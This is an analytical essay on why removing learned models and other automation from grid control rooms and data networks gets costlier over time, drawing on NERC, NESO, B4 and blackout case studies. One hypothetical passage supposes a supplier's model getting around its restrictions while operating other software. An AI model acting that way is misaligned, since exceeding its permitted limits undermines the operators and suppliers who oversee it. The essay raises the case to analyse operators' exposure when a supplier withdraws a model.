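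A colonoscopy depends on one doctor's eyes, but several people share the work in a control room and can catch each other's mistakes. This protects an operator only if they don't all rely on the same model. Suppose each of three people has a 60% chance of spotting a problem. If they look independently, the chance that at least one spots it is 1 − 0.4³, or about 94%. If all three start from the same model's list of flagged items, the chance may be hardly better than 60%.

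The available studies of grid operators record expectations and opinions, not performance. For *Being in Control* (2025), Svensson interviewed and surveyed control-room staff and other specialists in electric power. They expected automation to make operators' tasks more passive, which would make system failures harder to handle. Transmission grid operators nevertheless wanted more automation because the grid has become so complex. *Towards an AI assistant for power grid operators* (2020) lists overreliance and deskilling among the most damaging pitfalls for control rooms. In *Combating Worldwide Effects of Automation on Workforce Competency*, Burress, Grigoleit and Silva raise the same concern about console operators at petrochemical plants, where the automation is conventional.

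Grid staff may also be less trusting than doctors. Cassiadoro, Kincic and Becejac (2023), in *High Value Opportunities to Advance Automation in Electric Grid Control Rooms*, note that these staff are traditionally hesitant to accept new tools. People who distrust a model will keep checking it, at least until it has been right for a long time.

So the argument that control-room staff will lose skill relies on analogy. It is fairly strong for diagnosis and planning that people stop doing altogether, but it provides little evidence of how fast the loss would be or how much a team would make up for it.

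### Does training already solve the problem?

Grid operators lost much of their manual practice to conventional software long before learned models arrived, and they have managed this with training. CIGRE (2015) reported that companies run dedicated programmes to teach control-room staff technical skills and how to work under stress.

This is a good reply for dispatch itself. When a learned model replaces a solver, dispatchers do not lose a skill they use every day, because the solver was already doing the calculation. But the engineers who maintain the solver may lose the skill of maintaining it.

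The reply is weaker for work that people still do. Reviewing outage requests, interpreting alarms and finding the right procedure keep staff familiar with their grid, and language-model agents are meant to take over much of this work. Conventional automation is also replacing some of it. When Svensson wrote, Nordic operators still activated one kind of balancing reserve mainly by telephone, but they were automating this, partly because the trading period was shrinking from 60 minutes to 15. Staff who had to go back to the telephone might be too slow, even if training had kept them good at making the calls, because they would have four periods an hour to handle instead of one.

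Simulator training also has limits. Bainbridge pointed out that nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so training for extreme situations has to teach general strategies rather than specific responses. In Casner and colleagues' tests, pilots who sometimes practised with puzzling instrument readings in regular training handled the faults no better than the others. The researchers suggest that such training may cover only a few familiar failures.

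Bainbridge's final irony is that the most successful automation, which rarely needs help, may require the most training. Gan and Gan show why an organisation might sensibly do the opposite. In their mathematical model, staff and an automatic checker look for errors together. The better the checker is, the less an extra unit of human skill adds while the checker works, so the organisation pays for less practice. They illustrate this with invented values:

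| | Errors caught while the checker works | Errors caught when it first fails |
|---|---|---|
| Least informative checker | 86.8% | 75.0% |
| Most informative checker | 99.3% | 21.5% |

The organisation with the best checker foresees the loss of skill but has stopped routine practice altogether because it finds practice too expensive. Retraining begins as soon as the checker fails, but takes ten periods to narrow the gap to 6 percentage points. In the meantime, staff can catch more errors by being more suspicious. If they accept false alarms on 20% of sound items instead of 5%, they catch 50.6% of errors at the start of the failure instead of 21.5%. A control room could similarly run the grid with wider safety margins, at a higher cost.

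Gan and Gan also calculate how much spare skill an organisation needs if retraining is slow. Suppose training takes four periods to have an effect, and staff lose 10% of their skill each period. Their skill falls by 10% three times before the training helps, so they must start with about 1.37 (1/0.9³) times the skill they need.

### Records of the model's own decisions

Even well-trained staff need good records, and a learned model changes what the records contain. In the two-plant example, the cheapest way to supply 300 MW is to take 200 MW from plant A and 100 MW from plant B. Suppose a learned dispatcher is too cautious and takes 190 MW from A and 110 MW from B, which costs an extra 300 per hour. After a few years, every recent record of a 300 MW hour shows this split. An engineer who trains a new model to copy past dispatches will reproduce the mistake, and a new employee who looks up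 how the operator handles such an hour will learn it. The records will also no longer include the solver's prices, which explained why plant B was running.

Engineers who still have the solver can train a new model without using the old model's decisions. The recorded demand, offers and line outages are correct whatever the old model did with them, so engineers can run the solver on those conditions and train the new model on the results. They can't do this if the operator has scrapped the solver, or if people made the decisions before the model did.

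*Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015) describes this as a feedback loop, in which a model influences the data it later learns from. One remedy it suggests is to make some decisions at random, which is hardly acceptable for power plants. Another is to keep part of the data out of the model's influence, which an operator could do by having people review some outage requests without seeing the agents' report.

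Outage reviews need such a precaution because a missed error may never come to light. Suppose 700 requests arrive in a day, 20 of them contain a serious error, and the agents flag 15 of the 20. If reviewers examine only the flagged requests, the log will show 15 errors and 685 apparently sound requests. The agents will look perfect, and a successor trained on the log will learn to treat the five missed errors as normal. Some missed errors may cause visible trouble later, but many won't, because the grid usually has enough margin to absorb them.

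This problem affects demand forecasts less, because meters record actual demand, whatever the forecast was. The exception is a forecast that changes demand, for example when batteries charge and discharge according to it.

Written procedures and network data go out of date when people stop using or updating them. People who follow a procedure every week soon find a step that no longer works, but if nobody follows it, the mistake remains until an emergency. A solver needs current line limits, plant limits and a current list of possible failures. If engineers stop updating its data and five entries change each week, it will be missing 260 changes after a year.

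On most grids this is a small risk today, because the state estimator and the security check need much of the same data, and engineers have to keep them running anyway. In a data network, the routers update the map automatically. The link weights are more likely to become outdated, because engineers have little reason to adjust them while a central controller splits the traffic. Shortest-path routing would use those weights if the controller failed.

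The evidence for the feedback loop is drawn by analogy from other kinds of software. No one has yet measured the decay of procedures, solver data and link weights, so the claim that they decay rests on argument.

### Hidden debt and undeclared consumers

Sculley and colleagues were engineers at Google and drew on experience with learned models in live use. Programmers call the extra work later created by shortcuts that made a system quick to build "technical debt". The debt is hidden when nobody can see it in the code. Standard tools can list which parts of a program call which others, but few comparable tools could list which programs used a model's data.

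The paper warns in particular about undeclared consumers, which are programs that use a model's output without the knowledge of the model's owners. For example, an engineer who needs a demand figure by a deadline may take a forecast from a shared database because it is the most convenient one. An operator that keeps a list of which models rely on each other will miss such users and underestimate how hard the forecasting model would be to remove.

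Changing one input to a model can also upset how it uses the others, because the model learns how much weight to give each input in view of all the rest. This problem is known by the slogan "Changing Anything Changes Everything". For example, a model may learn to compensate for errors in its input. If someone then corrects those errors, the model keeps compensating and makes new errors.

### One forecast and three users

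An example with invented numbers shows how this could happen on a grid. A learned model forecasts the evening peak in demand. Its forecasts are 20 MW too low on average, and the errors scatter around that average with a standard deviation of 15 MW. It also tends to place the peak an hour too early. Three groups use the forecast:

- **Reserve buyers** have noticed that the forecast runs low. They buy 20 MW to cover the average error, plus twice the scatter, which makes 20 + 2 × 15 = 50 MW. If the errors follow a bell curve, demand exceeds the forecast plus the reserve on about 2% of evenings.
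- **A battery scheduling program** reads the forecast from a shared database. From past results it has learned to discharge its 30 MW an hour after the forecast peak, which is when the real peak comes.
- **Maintenance planners** copy the forecast into a spreadsheet. They may take a certain plant out of service if peak demand will stay below 900 MW. Because the forecast runs 20 MW low, they approve the work only if it is below 880 MW.

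Now the operator removes the model and returns to an older forecast, which is right on average and gets the hour right but has a scatter of 40 MW. If nobody changes anything else, the 50 MW of reserve is only 1.25 times the scatter, and demand exceeds the forecast by more than the reserve on about 11% of evenings. The battery program still waits an hour, so it misses the peak. If the operator was counting on those 30 MW, only 20 MW of cover remains, and demand exceeds the forecast by more than that on about 31% of evenings. The operator can often avoid a blackout by calling on other plants or neighbouring grids, but it would have to do so on nearly one evening in three.

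At first, the maintenance planners' errors are on the safe side. When the new forecast is 890 MW, they refuse repairs that their rule was meant to allow. The repairs pile up, and a plant with overdue repairs is more likely to fail.

The forecast's owners would probably warn the reserve buyers, who could then buy 80 MW. But they can't warn the battery program's team if they don't know the program uses the forecast. Even if engineers improved the forecast by removing the 20 MW bias and correcting the hour, the reserve buyers would pay for 20 MW they no longer needed, and the battery would still discharge too late. Sculley and colleagues describe an extreme form of this problem, in which engineers stack one correcting model on another until improving any one of them makes the whole system worse.

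An operator who leaves the old method unused inside the live software, hoping to avoid all this, takes on other risks. Sculley and colleagues cite Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost $465 million in 45 minutes, apparently because obsolete experimental code behaved unexpectedly. They recommend restricting access to a model's output to registered users and giving them a fixed version of it that changes only after tests. Fixed versions become outdated, however, and someone has to maintain them.

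Sculley and colleagues do not count how often undeclared consumers occur, and they acknowledge that technical debt has no strict measure. Their evidence applies to grids mainly by analogy, and control-room software may well have tighter access controls than a web company's software. A little direct evidence comes from PJM, where changes in market data kept breaking the displays of a learned tool for detecting abnormal bids. This shows that a grid operator's models can depend on data that others change.

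### How one kind of decay speeds up another

The most direct way to practise working without a model is to switch it off for an hour. This is easy while the model has one user, but once the battery program and the maintenance planners also need its forecast, switching it off disrupts their work too, so the operator has a reason to practise less often. Staff who never work without the model don't use the old procedures, so they don't correct them. If instructors then build simulator exercises from recent events, trainees learn from a grid that the model was helping to run.

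Staff turnover adds to the problem. The planner who lowered the limit from 900 to 880 MW knows why she did it, but her successor finds only the number in a spreadsheet and will probably leave it there after the forecast has changed. By then the operator has no record of the reason for the figure and has lost the person who could have noticed the error.

This chain of effects is an argument rather than a finding, and Gan and Gan caution that existing studies do not isolate even the first step, the effect of less practice on later performance. How fast the chain unfolds would also depend on how the operator organises the work. Reviewers who examine a sample of outage requests each week without the agents' help keep up their skills and produce records that the agents did not shape. They also find out which other teams have started waiting for the agents' report.

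## What would removal cost, and why does the cost grow?

Even an operator with well-trained staff and up-to-date records has to pay to remove a learned model. The cost depends first on what replaces it. The operator can reload an earlier version, install another supplier's model, go back to a solver, or hand the work to people.

### Four replacements and their costs

Reloading an earlier version is the quickest kind of removal. It may take minutes if engineers kept the old parameters and the input data still has the same format. It fixes only faults introduced by an update, so a weakness common to every version, such as underestimating record cold, remains. The old version also has to suit today's grid or network. ERCOT retrains its battery forecast every morning, so yesterday's version is nearly as good as today's, but a version from last year would have learned from a much smaller battery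 fleet. DOTE stops working when a new site joins the network, and so do all its earlier versions.

Another supplier's model may not make the old model's errors, but it will make others, and staff and programs that had adjusted to the old errors will have to adjust again. The operator also needs records of past inputs and results to test the new model. If only the old supplier has them, the operator has to collect new ones first.

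Replacing a learned system with a solver restores explicit limits and reasons, if the solver still works and is fast enough. Using people instead requires less software but far more working hours. One control-room desk must be staffed 168 hours a week, which takes four or five full-time employees before allowing for holidays and training.

| Replacement | Service lost | Capacity to buy | Staff | Data and software to rebuild | Risk during the change |
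|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier version | Little, if the grid has changed little | Usually none | A few engineers for hours | None, if engineers kept the old files | Old faults come back |
| Another supplier's model | Some accuracy at first | Extra reserve during the trial | Engineers and reviewers for months | Data links, tests, training records | Unfamiliar errors |
| Solver | Speed, or some quality | Computers, reserve or link capacity | Specialists who can maintain it | Equipment limits, list of possible failures | Answers arrive too late |
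| People | Many small decisions | Wide safety margins | Whole shifts, day and night | Procedures, displays, exercises | Overload while staff regain practice |

### When does removal pay?

Call the sum of these five costs R, and the harm that the operator expects from keeping the model H. Removal pays only while

R < H

Solvers and people make mistakes too, so H should include only the harm that the replacement would avoid.

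Suppose an operator discovers a flaw in a learned dispatcher. Each year there is a 2% chance that it causes an accident costing 100 million, and a solver would not have the flaw. Over the next five years, the expected harm is 5 × 0.02 × 100 = 10 million. The removal costs below, also invented, are in millions:

| | Flaw found in the first year | Flaw found in the sixth year |
|---|---|---|
| Service lost | 1 | 3 |
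| Capacity to buy | 0 | 6 |
| Staff | 1 | 3 |
| Data and software | 1 | 2 |
| Risk during the change | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 4 | 16 |

Removing the model would leave the operator 6 million better off in the first year but 6 million worse off in the sixth. A rising removal cost can therefore do harm even if nobody ever removes anything, because it leads the operator to keep a model that is as dangerous as before.

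The answer also depends on whose losses H includes. The operator pays for the removal, but its customers bear most of the harm from a blackout. An operator that leaves customers' losses out of H will keep a flawed model for too long.

Some of the growth in R comes from other models that rely on the one being removed, and some from staff losing practice. The largest item in the example is capacity, which can grow even if the operator has only one model and drills its staff every week.

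### How a network uses up its spare capacity

In the network with two 10 Gb/s links, the fallback is to send everything over the shorter link. What this costs depends on how much traffic the network has come to carry:

| Traffic (Gb/s) | Load on each link with an even split | Traffic lost on the fallback |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 45% | None |
| 12 | 60% | 2 Gb/s (17%) |
| 18 | 90% | 8 Gb/s (44%) |

At 9 Gb/s, engineers could switch off traffic engineering and no user would notice. Switching it off would lose 2 Gb/s of traffic at 12 Gb/s and 8 Gb/s at 18 Gb/s. The loss quadruples while traffic grows by half, because the shorter link can carry 10 Gb/s and everything above that is lost. The program that splits the traffic is the same at all three levels, and the network works well at each of them while the program is running.

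An operator without traffic engineering would have had to enlarge the shorter link once traffic approached 10 Gb/s. So the 8 Gb/s is partly capacity that an operator with traffic engineering put off buying, and that operator could use the money for other things in the meantime. But an operator that has to remove the program immediately can't wait for a new link.

This loss comes from giving up traffic engineering altogether. If a solver replaces a learned model and finishes in time, it will also put 9 Gb/s on each link, and the network will lose nothing. An operator with that solver ready doesn't need to buy 8 Gb/s of extra capacity as insurance.

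### Google's full links

Something similar happened on B4, the private network that connects Google's data centres. *B4* (Jain, Kumar and colleagues, 2013) describes the network after three years of use. No learned model was involved. A central program written by engineers divided the traffic, much as a solver would.

According to Jain and colleagues, operators of long-distance networks typically kept average use at 30 to 40% of capacity, which hid almost every link or router failure from customers. Links in B4, Google's network between data centres, averaged 70%, and the busiest ran close to 100%. If a network loses half its capacity, a load of 35% becomes 70% of what remains, but a load of 70% becomes 140%, more than the network can carry. Google could accept that risk because much of B4's traffic consisted of large copies between data centres, which can slow down or wait while urgent traffic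 goes first.

Google's engineers could switch the central program off and return to shortest-path routing. In a test, the changeover itself interrupted no traffic. Using one day of real traffic data, Jain and colleagues calculated that the program raised the network's throughput by 14% on average compared with shortest-path routing. These results suggest that removing the program would do fairly little harm.

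Average use understates how much capacity rerouting can save. Jain and colleagues describe an urgent data copy that runs for eight hours once a week and needs half the capacity of a shortest path. Moving it to another route improves average use over the week by only 5%, but halves the capacity Google has to install. An operator that tested its fallback on any other day would miss the hours that determine most of the cost.

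Users' expectations can rise as well. The slides for *B4 and After* (Hong, Mandal and colleagues, 2018) show that B4's traffic grew more than a hundredfold while its availability standard rose from 99% to 99.99%. That change cut the allowed failure time from about 88 hours a year to 53 minutes. A fallback that loses important traffic for an afternoon might have been tolerable under the old standard but would far exceed the new limit. The slides do not show how B4 would perform with shortest-path routing at the higher load.

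More recent evidence suggests that cloud companies would be reluctant to buy back the spare capacity. *Stable and Fault-Tolerant Decentralized Traffic Engineering* (Devraj, Krishnaswamy and colleagues, 2025) calls it prohibitively expensive to keep 30% of every link free. The paper also reports that operators have been slow to deploy learned methods, which cope poorly with new conditions and are hard to interpret. Removing a learned router would therefore cost most of these companies little today, because they don't have one. But conventional programs have probably already used up much of the spare capacity that would make a later removal easy.

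### Holding less reserve in Britain

A grid can lose headroom in a similar way if a better forecast allows its operator to hold less reserve. Britain's system operator, NESO (National Grid ESO until 2024), has worked on a learned model that recommends a reserve level for each half-hour, using inputs such as the wind forecast and the time of day. The operator's older method sets reserve levels twice a year, when the clocks change, from statistics on past errors.

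*Dynamic Reserve Setting* (Evans, Kalair and colleagues, 2022) tested a prototype meant to recommend enough reserve for all but one in 365 half-hours. Its recommendation four hours ahead was too low 0.43% of the time, compared with 2.66% for the older method. Over a year, that would be about 75 half-hours instead of 466. The prototype's worst shortfall was 1,490 MW, compared with 4,406 MW for the older method.

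The older method got worse between 2018 and 2021. If that trend is real, a fallback can deteriorate even when staff maintain it, because the grid changes. However, the comparison gave the learned model an advantage, because Evans and colleagues trained it on a random three quarters of the days and tested it on the days in between, while the older method had to predict the future. The two methods also defined the required reserve differently.

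According to National Grid ESO's *Probabilistic Machine Learning Solution for Dynamic Reserve Setting* (2023), a later version of the model recommended 380 MW less upward reserve (spare capacity that covers a shortage of supply) than the older method. An operator that relied on the lower figure would have to buy those 380 MW again if it removed the model, and this capacity could easily cost more than the software. Even at an invented price of £1 per megawatt per hour, it would cost £3.3 million a year, about eight times the £417,000 that National Grid ESO spent on extending the project.

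The operator can buy the reserve back quickly only if plant owners still have it to sell. If they earn less from reserve for several years, some may close old plants, and replacing those takes much longer than reinstalling a program.

The 380 MW figure is a project result, and it is unclear how much the control room relies on the model. NESO's *Balancing Programme Webinar* (2026) lists the model under recent progress, because fixed levels "over-hold reserve", but a further stage of its implementation was still on the roadmap. The cost of removing it may therefore still be low.

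### More instructions than people can send

NESO also shows how a grid can outgrow manual control. In December 2023, it launched a platform that chooses a set of batteries or other small units and instructs them all at once. The platform uses a conventional optimiser, so this is evidence about automation in general rather than machine learning specifically.

Before the new platform launched, control-room staff could send two or three instructions a minute, according to National Grid ESO's *Enhancing Storage in the Balancing Mechanism (BM)* (2024). Utility Week's *Opening up balancing to batteries* reports that an instruction for a single unit typically took an engineer about 40 seconds. The platform was designed to send up to 300 instructions in one run, at five a second, according to National Grid ESO's *GCDF* (2023), a briefing for the companies that receive the instructions. At that rate,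 300 instructions would take one minute, compared with 100 to 150 minutes for staff sending two or three a minute.

In the platform's first weeks, the control room could still work without it. While engineers repaired a defect over Christmas, staff went back to managing the batteries without it, as they had done until only days before.

Modo Energy, a company that analyses battery markets, found that batteries received grouped instructions 126 times a day in the week after the platform's relaunch in January 2024, up from 94 the week before. The total energy that batteries were told to deliver or absorb rose by only 8%, but the average per instruction fell by 48% because the control room was using more units, and smaller ones. To get the same result by hand, staff would need to send about twice as many instructions as before.

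They could instead call on a few large plants and pass over cheaper batteries, which the industry calls skipping. ESS News' *Lower skip rates for UK battery storage but NESO plans further reform* (2026) reports that the skip rate for batteries fell from 49% in the first half of 2025 to 38% in the first half of 2026. Skipping has several causes, including full power lines, so the fall doesn't measure the platform's effect, but it suggests that returning to manual control would now mean skipping more cheap batteries than it would have a year earlier.

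For now, large plants make the manual fallback workable. If the control room suddenly needs 400 MW, one engineer can call on a big gas plant with a single instruction, which takes 40 seconds. Getting the same power from 20 MW batteries takes that engineer twenty instructions and more than 13 minutes, longer than the ten minutes central control normally has to restore the frequency. As large plants close, manual control gets slower even if engineers stay as skilled as before.

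### Two faults, two decisions

The platform's first two months also give a small example of weighing removal against harm. A few days after launch, National Grid ESO found a defect that months of testing had missed. In rare cases, the optimiser could issue a very expensive instruction to a fast-moving unit without warning the user. The operator stopped using the platform for batteries over Christmas and resumed on 8 January, after the defect was fixed.

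Within days, another defect caused some instructions to run slightly into a unit's more expensive price range, again without a warning. This time the operator kept the platform running for the four weeks it took to fix the problem, explaining that the value of using the platform was "so high" and the cost of the defect very low by comparison.

Both decisions look reasonable, and the second defect cost much less than the first. Two cases in two months are too few to show a trend, but the operator's reasoning was based partly on the platform's value. If that value keeps rising, the operator will accept larger and larger defects by the same reasoning.

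Some of NESO's choices keep removal costs down. It planned to have additional full-time dispatch engineers working around the clock by spring 2025, so automation has not simply replaced people there. In March 2026 it was also running a new national optimiser in parallel with its older technology, and going back costs almost nothing while both are running.

NESO's roadmap to 2028 includes the complete decommissioning of its older balancing systems. There are good reasons to retire them, since they handle batteries poorly and need maintenance. But once NESO has shut them down and power companies have disconnected, going back would require every one of those companies to reconnect.

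### The danger of changing over

Removing a model is risky. Engineers often limit such risks by changing one region at a time, but on a data network, running the model in some regions and its replacement in others can cause congestion that neither would cause alone.

Devraj and colleagues found the problem on cloud networks that several independent controllers share, each in charge of one part. The controllers run the same kind of solver, but their estimates of demand differ slightly. In one example, 150 Gb/s must cross the network by two routes. The first controller puts 100 on the northern route and 50 on the southern one, while the second does the opposite. Each plan works by itself, but when the northern traffic passes from the first controller's area into the second's, 100 Gb/s arrives where the second controller has planned for 50. On real networks, such disagreements could overload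 links by 30%.

A learned model and a solver would probably disagree at least as much as two copies of the same solver, so an operator that replaced one with the other region by region might see its worst congestion halfway through. Changing everything at once avoids the disagreement but puts the whole network at risk if the replacement fails. For solvers, Devraj and colleagues propose adding a term to the optimisation so that small differences in demand lead to small differences in routing. In their tests, this cut the congestion to one-fourteenth.

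Rarely used recovery steps can also fail when engineers need them. B4's one large outage in its first three years began during planned work, when someone gave a new switch the same ID number as an existing one. Engineers restarted the control servers, a response Jain and colleagues consider very reasonable, but the heavy load exposed a hidden fault that kept the servers from recovering. The network came back only after engineers took all traffic off the site, turned off the central program and restarted the controllers from scratch. Jain and colleagues recommend testing such rare operations under stress.

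### When the supplier withdraws the model

An operator that chooses to remove a model can do so in a mild week in spring, but it has no say in the date if a supplier withdraws the model.

A supplier might discover that its most capable model can get around its restrictions when it operates other software. The supplier could then block every customer from using the model that way until it had better safeguards. A control-room agent that looks up outage records or starts a power-flow solver would stop working, even if it had never caused any trouble.

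In this hypothetical case, the supplier would have a good safety reason to act at once. A contract promising the operator several months' notice would help only if the supplier were willing to keep running a model it considered unsafe.

The supplier makes such a decision by comparing its own costs and risks. A control room will have to pay its removal cost, R, even if R is far higher than H, the harm it expects from the model.

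An operator's exposure depends on where the model runs. ERCOT trains its own battery forecasters, so a supplier that went out of business could not switch them off, but a language model on a supplier's computers can stop at once. Suppose an operator's outage-review agents save 40 hours of work a day, as CAISO's may do. If the supplier gives two days' notice and a replacement takes six weeks to install and test, people have to do the reviews for 40 days, which takes 1,600 hours. That is roughly a year's work for one person, and an operator could cope if enough trained reviewers were available from the first day. The supplier's other customers would also be looking for replacements, and for people to install them, during those six weeks.

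### Do AI coding tools make removal cheap?

The best reason to expect removal costs to fall is that AI systems now write software. An agent could connect an old solver to current data, translate outdated code, or search an operator's programs for everything that reads a certain forecast. The search could be especially valuable because the costs that come from unknown uses of a model's output are among the hardest to estimate.

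Klotz (2026), in *The Buy-or-Build Decision, Revisited*, examines how AI coding tools affect companies' choice between buying software and writing their own. The analysis is conceptual and includes no new measurements. Klotz accepts that building has become much cheaper, but cites an old rule of thumb that operating, maintaining and eventually retiring a system makes up 60 to 80% of its lifetime cost. Even if writing the first version cost nothing, the total would fall by only 20 to 40%. The saving could be larger because AI tools can also help with maintenance, though Klotz expects AI-written code to need additional checking and upkeep.

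How much AI tools could lower the cost of removal depends on how much of that cost is software. In the example of the flawed dispatcher, data and software account for 2 million of the 16 million total in the sixth year. If AI tools made that part free, removal would still cost 14 million, more than the 10 million of expected harm it would avoid. Cheaper code would make a bigger difference in the first year, when software is a quarter of the total. It would also help an operator whose only obstacle is an old solver that nobody has connected to current data.

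NESO's current migration shows that much work can remain after the software is written. Control rooms and power companies exchange plans and instructions through two electronic systems, which NESO is moving to its new platform. NESO had finished its own software for the move by March 2026, but it and the companies still had to change network connections, test every software supplier's product and agree on dates for the switch. NESO had already postponed the move to between April and June.

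Some problems also appear only in real data. NESO is introducing new figures that battery owners use to report how much energy they can deliver. It collected two days of data from 19 units and found that the figures overstated the available energy, because some of it was already committed to other services. NESO then changed its method. A coding agent could have made the change quickly, but only after someone had collected the data.

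Cheaper migration can also reduce dependence, depending on how the operator uses the tool. If an agent writes a solver interface once and the operator's own engineers can read and repair it, they can keep it working without the agent. The operator then depends less on its old supplier and hardly at all on the agent's supplier. If the engineers need the agent to repair the code, the operator owns the code but still needs an outside company to keep it running. Klotz describes in-house development with AI as this kind of mixture of ownership and dependence, and expects companies to keep buying most of their mission-critical systems. He adds that software suppliers use the same tools to build features that make their products harder to leave.

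An operator can find out which case applies by taking the coding tool away for a day and asking its engineers to fix a fault in the code. The result matters most if one company supplies both the model in the control room and the coding tool engineers would use to replace it, because that company could withdraw both at once.

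## What happened when operators lost their automation?

Grid and network operators have often lost software they rely on, usually without warning, and several have published detailed accounts of how they coped. Nearly all of that software was conventional, so these events are weak evidence about how learned models fail. They are better evidence about how soon staff notice a loss, what they fall back on, and how long they can keep going.

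### How often control-room software fails

Customers almost never notice when an energy management system fails. NERC's *Analysis and Risk Mitigations for Loss of EMS Functions (2018–2020)* (2021) counts 88 reported failures in North America in 2018, 74 in 2019 and 58 in 2020. The median failure lasted about an hour, and none of the 220 led to the loss of a generator, a line or any customer's supply.

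The fall from 88 to 58 is at least partly due to a change in reporting. A rule that took effect in April 2019 made clear that operators had to report only a complete loss of monitoring or control lasting 30 minutes or more. Reports of failed state estimators and security checks, which are partial losses, fell 60% from 2018 to 2020. But failures of SCADA, the part of the system that collects measurements and sends commands to equipment, rose from 24 in 2019 to 30 in 2020. NERC found that some operators responded slowly in 2020 because they lacked adequate plans for staff working remotely or in split shifts at backup control centres.

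The latest figures are similar. NERC's *State of Reliability* (2025) lists 42 failures in 2024, up from 33 the year before, and 27 of them were complete losses of monitoring or control. Again, no customer lost power. From 2020 to 2024, the average failure lasted 77 minutes and the systems were available 99.992% of the time. For a single system, that is about 42 minutes of failure a year, or one average failure every 22 months. Some causes were mundane. One control centre lost contact with another because the licence for their secure connection had expired, and another operator lost its whole view of the grid after incorrectly setting up a replacement for a broken clock.

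The grid probably keeps running through these failures because it can operate for an hour with little input from the control room. Governors keep responding to frequency, plants can keep following their last instructions, and a grid that met the N-1 criterion when operators lost their displays can lose one element and stay within its limits. Staff can also telephone power plants and neighbouring operators.

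Even after 220 harmless failures, the true rate of harm could be as high as 3 in 220, or about 1 in 70, by a common statistical rule of thumb. The danger is that something else goes wrong on the grid during the same hour as a failure.

### The alarms that stopped in August 2003

Operators at FirstEnergy, a utility in Ohio, lost their automation on 14 August 2003. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout*, the official investigation, reconstructs the afternoon minute by minute. According to its abstract, an estimated 50 million people lived in the area affected by the blackout.

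Trouble began at MISO, which supervised reliability in FirstEnergy's area. At 12:15 its state estimator produced an unusable result because its data did not show that a certain line was out of service. To find the fault, an analyst turned off the trigger that ran the program every five minutes. He corrected the line's status but went to lunch without turning the trigger back on. By the time staff noticed, at about 14:40, another line had failed, and that outage was also missing from the program's data. A MISO operator mistakenly said that this line was working, and engineers spent 20 minutes trying to get a usable result. The tools were fully working again at 16:04, two minutes before the cascade began.

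FirstEnergy's own alarms had stopped at 14:14, when the alarm program stalled on one event and new data piled up behind it. The server running the program failed at 14:41. A backup took over automatically, but the stalled program moved to it with everything else, and the backup failed 13 minutes later. Computer staff restarted the main server at 15:08 and saw every program running. The alarms were still frozen, but the staff didn't ask the control room whether they worked.

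The rest of the system was still collecting correct measurements most of the time, so operators could have checked the displays one by one, slowly, if they had known they needed to. They took the lack of alarms to mean that all was well. Between 15:05 and 15:41, three major lines touched overgrown trees and shut down, each while carrying less than its rated load. A neighbouring utility, AEP, had already phoned at 14:32 about a brief failure of one of these lines, but the FirstEnergy operator had no alarm for it and dismissed the report. Calls from a nuclear plant, MISO and PJM did not change the operators' assessment either. Paper charts in the control room showed flat lines, and there is no sign that anyone noticed.

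According to NERC's 2004 report, *August 14, 2003, Blackout*, more than 90 minutes passed before the operators began to suspect the alarm program. On a typical day, scores of routine alarms would have arrived in that time. FirstEnergy also had no map display that showed the whole grid at a glance, and its staff didn't practise running the security check by hand.

FirstEnergy's computer staff finally heard about the alarm fault at 15:42 and discussed a full restart with the operators. They decided against it because the grid was already precarious and the restart would have left the control room with even less information until it finished. The supplier later told the staff that a restart would have fixed the fault.

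FirstEnergy also lost its automatic generation control twice that afternoon, for about 15 minutes each time, but the investigators found that this had no effect on the blackout. The loss of alarms did contribute, because the operators didn't know the alarms had stopped working. The alarms had been out for 112 minutes when the cascade became practically unstoppable, not much longer than today's average failure of 77 minutes.

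NERC attributes the blackout to decisions by people and organisations, not to the alarm program or the trees. It says the blackout might not have happened if any one of the causes it lists had been absent. If FirstEnergy had trimmed its trees, it would probably have got through an afternoon without working alarms, as other utilities do.

### Closing breakers by hand in Ukraine

On 23 December 2015, attackers who had broken into the computers of three Ukrainian distribution companies opened circuit breakers at more than 50 substations, according to the *Precursor Analysis Report* (2025) from CyOTE, a US programme that studies attacks on industrial control systems. CCDCOE's *Power grid cyberattack in Ukraine (2015)*, an entry in a legal database on cyber operations, reports that nearly 225,000 consumers lost power. At one of the companies, Kyivoblenergo, the attack disconnected 30 substations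 for three hours from about 3:35 pm, according to SANS and E-ISAC's *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016).

The companies could no longer trust their SCADA systems, so they stopped using them. According to an early account by SANS, a computer-security training organisation, field staff went to the substations, switched them from automatic to manual mode and closed the breakers by hand. Every customer had power again within three to six hours. The attackers' software was still on the machines, so the companies then had to run their grids without central control. CCDCOE notes that they kept operating under constraints.

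This fallback worked because people could still operate the substation equipment by hand and the companies had crews to send. Its speed depends mainly on the number of crews. Suppose a crew needs an hour to drive to a substation, check it and close its breakers. Ten crews can then restore 50 substations in five hours, while five crews need ten hours. A company that has automated its substations and cut its field staff still has the breakers, but it restores power more slowly. SANS similarly warns that utilities that rely more on automation may be unable to restore large parts of their systems by hand.

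Manual switching is also much simpler than dispatch. The crews had to reconnect customers to a transmission grid that was still working, and someone else was balancing its supply and demand.

### Directing power plants by hand in Australia

In June 2022, people had to take over a large part of dispatch in eastern and southern Australia. *NEM market suspension and operational challenges in June 2022* (2022), by AEMO, the market operator that balances the grid there, describes the events. The supply of offers from power plants, which the dispatch software needs as input, failed, although the software itself never broke down.

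Fuel was expensive that winter, many plants were out of service, and wind and solar output was low. When prices in a region stay high for long enough, Australian rules cap them at A$300 per megawatt-hour. The cap took effect in Queensland on 12 June and in three more regions the next day, and many plant owners then offered less capacity. AEMO had to order them to make the withheld capacity available. Without these orders and other emergency measures, the forecast shortfall would at times have reached about a third of peak winter demand.

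The orders covered 3,544 MW of capacity on 13 June, 4,668 MW on 14 June and 4,945 MW on 15 June. Control-room staff and planners worked them out largely by hand, partly by asking plant owners how much fuel they had left, and typed them into the dispatch program as extra conditions. Soon the conditions contradicted each other. In the two-plant example, this would happen if plant B had to produce at least 150 MW and plant A at least 200 MW when the city needs only 300 MW. No dispatch can satisfy both conditions, so someone has to decide which one to relax.

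AEMO's staff normally resolve such a conflict by hand once or twice a year, and they hadn't needed to in the previous 12 months. Then about 200 five-minute intervals needed it within three days, nearly a quarter of the 864 intervals in that period. AEMO's *Market suspension FAQs June 2022* (2022) reports that the share was at times as high as 50%. Staff couldn't keep up, and intervals with unresolved conflicts had no valid price.

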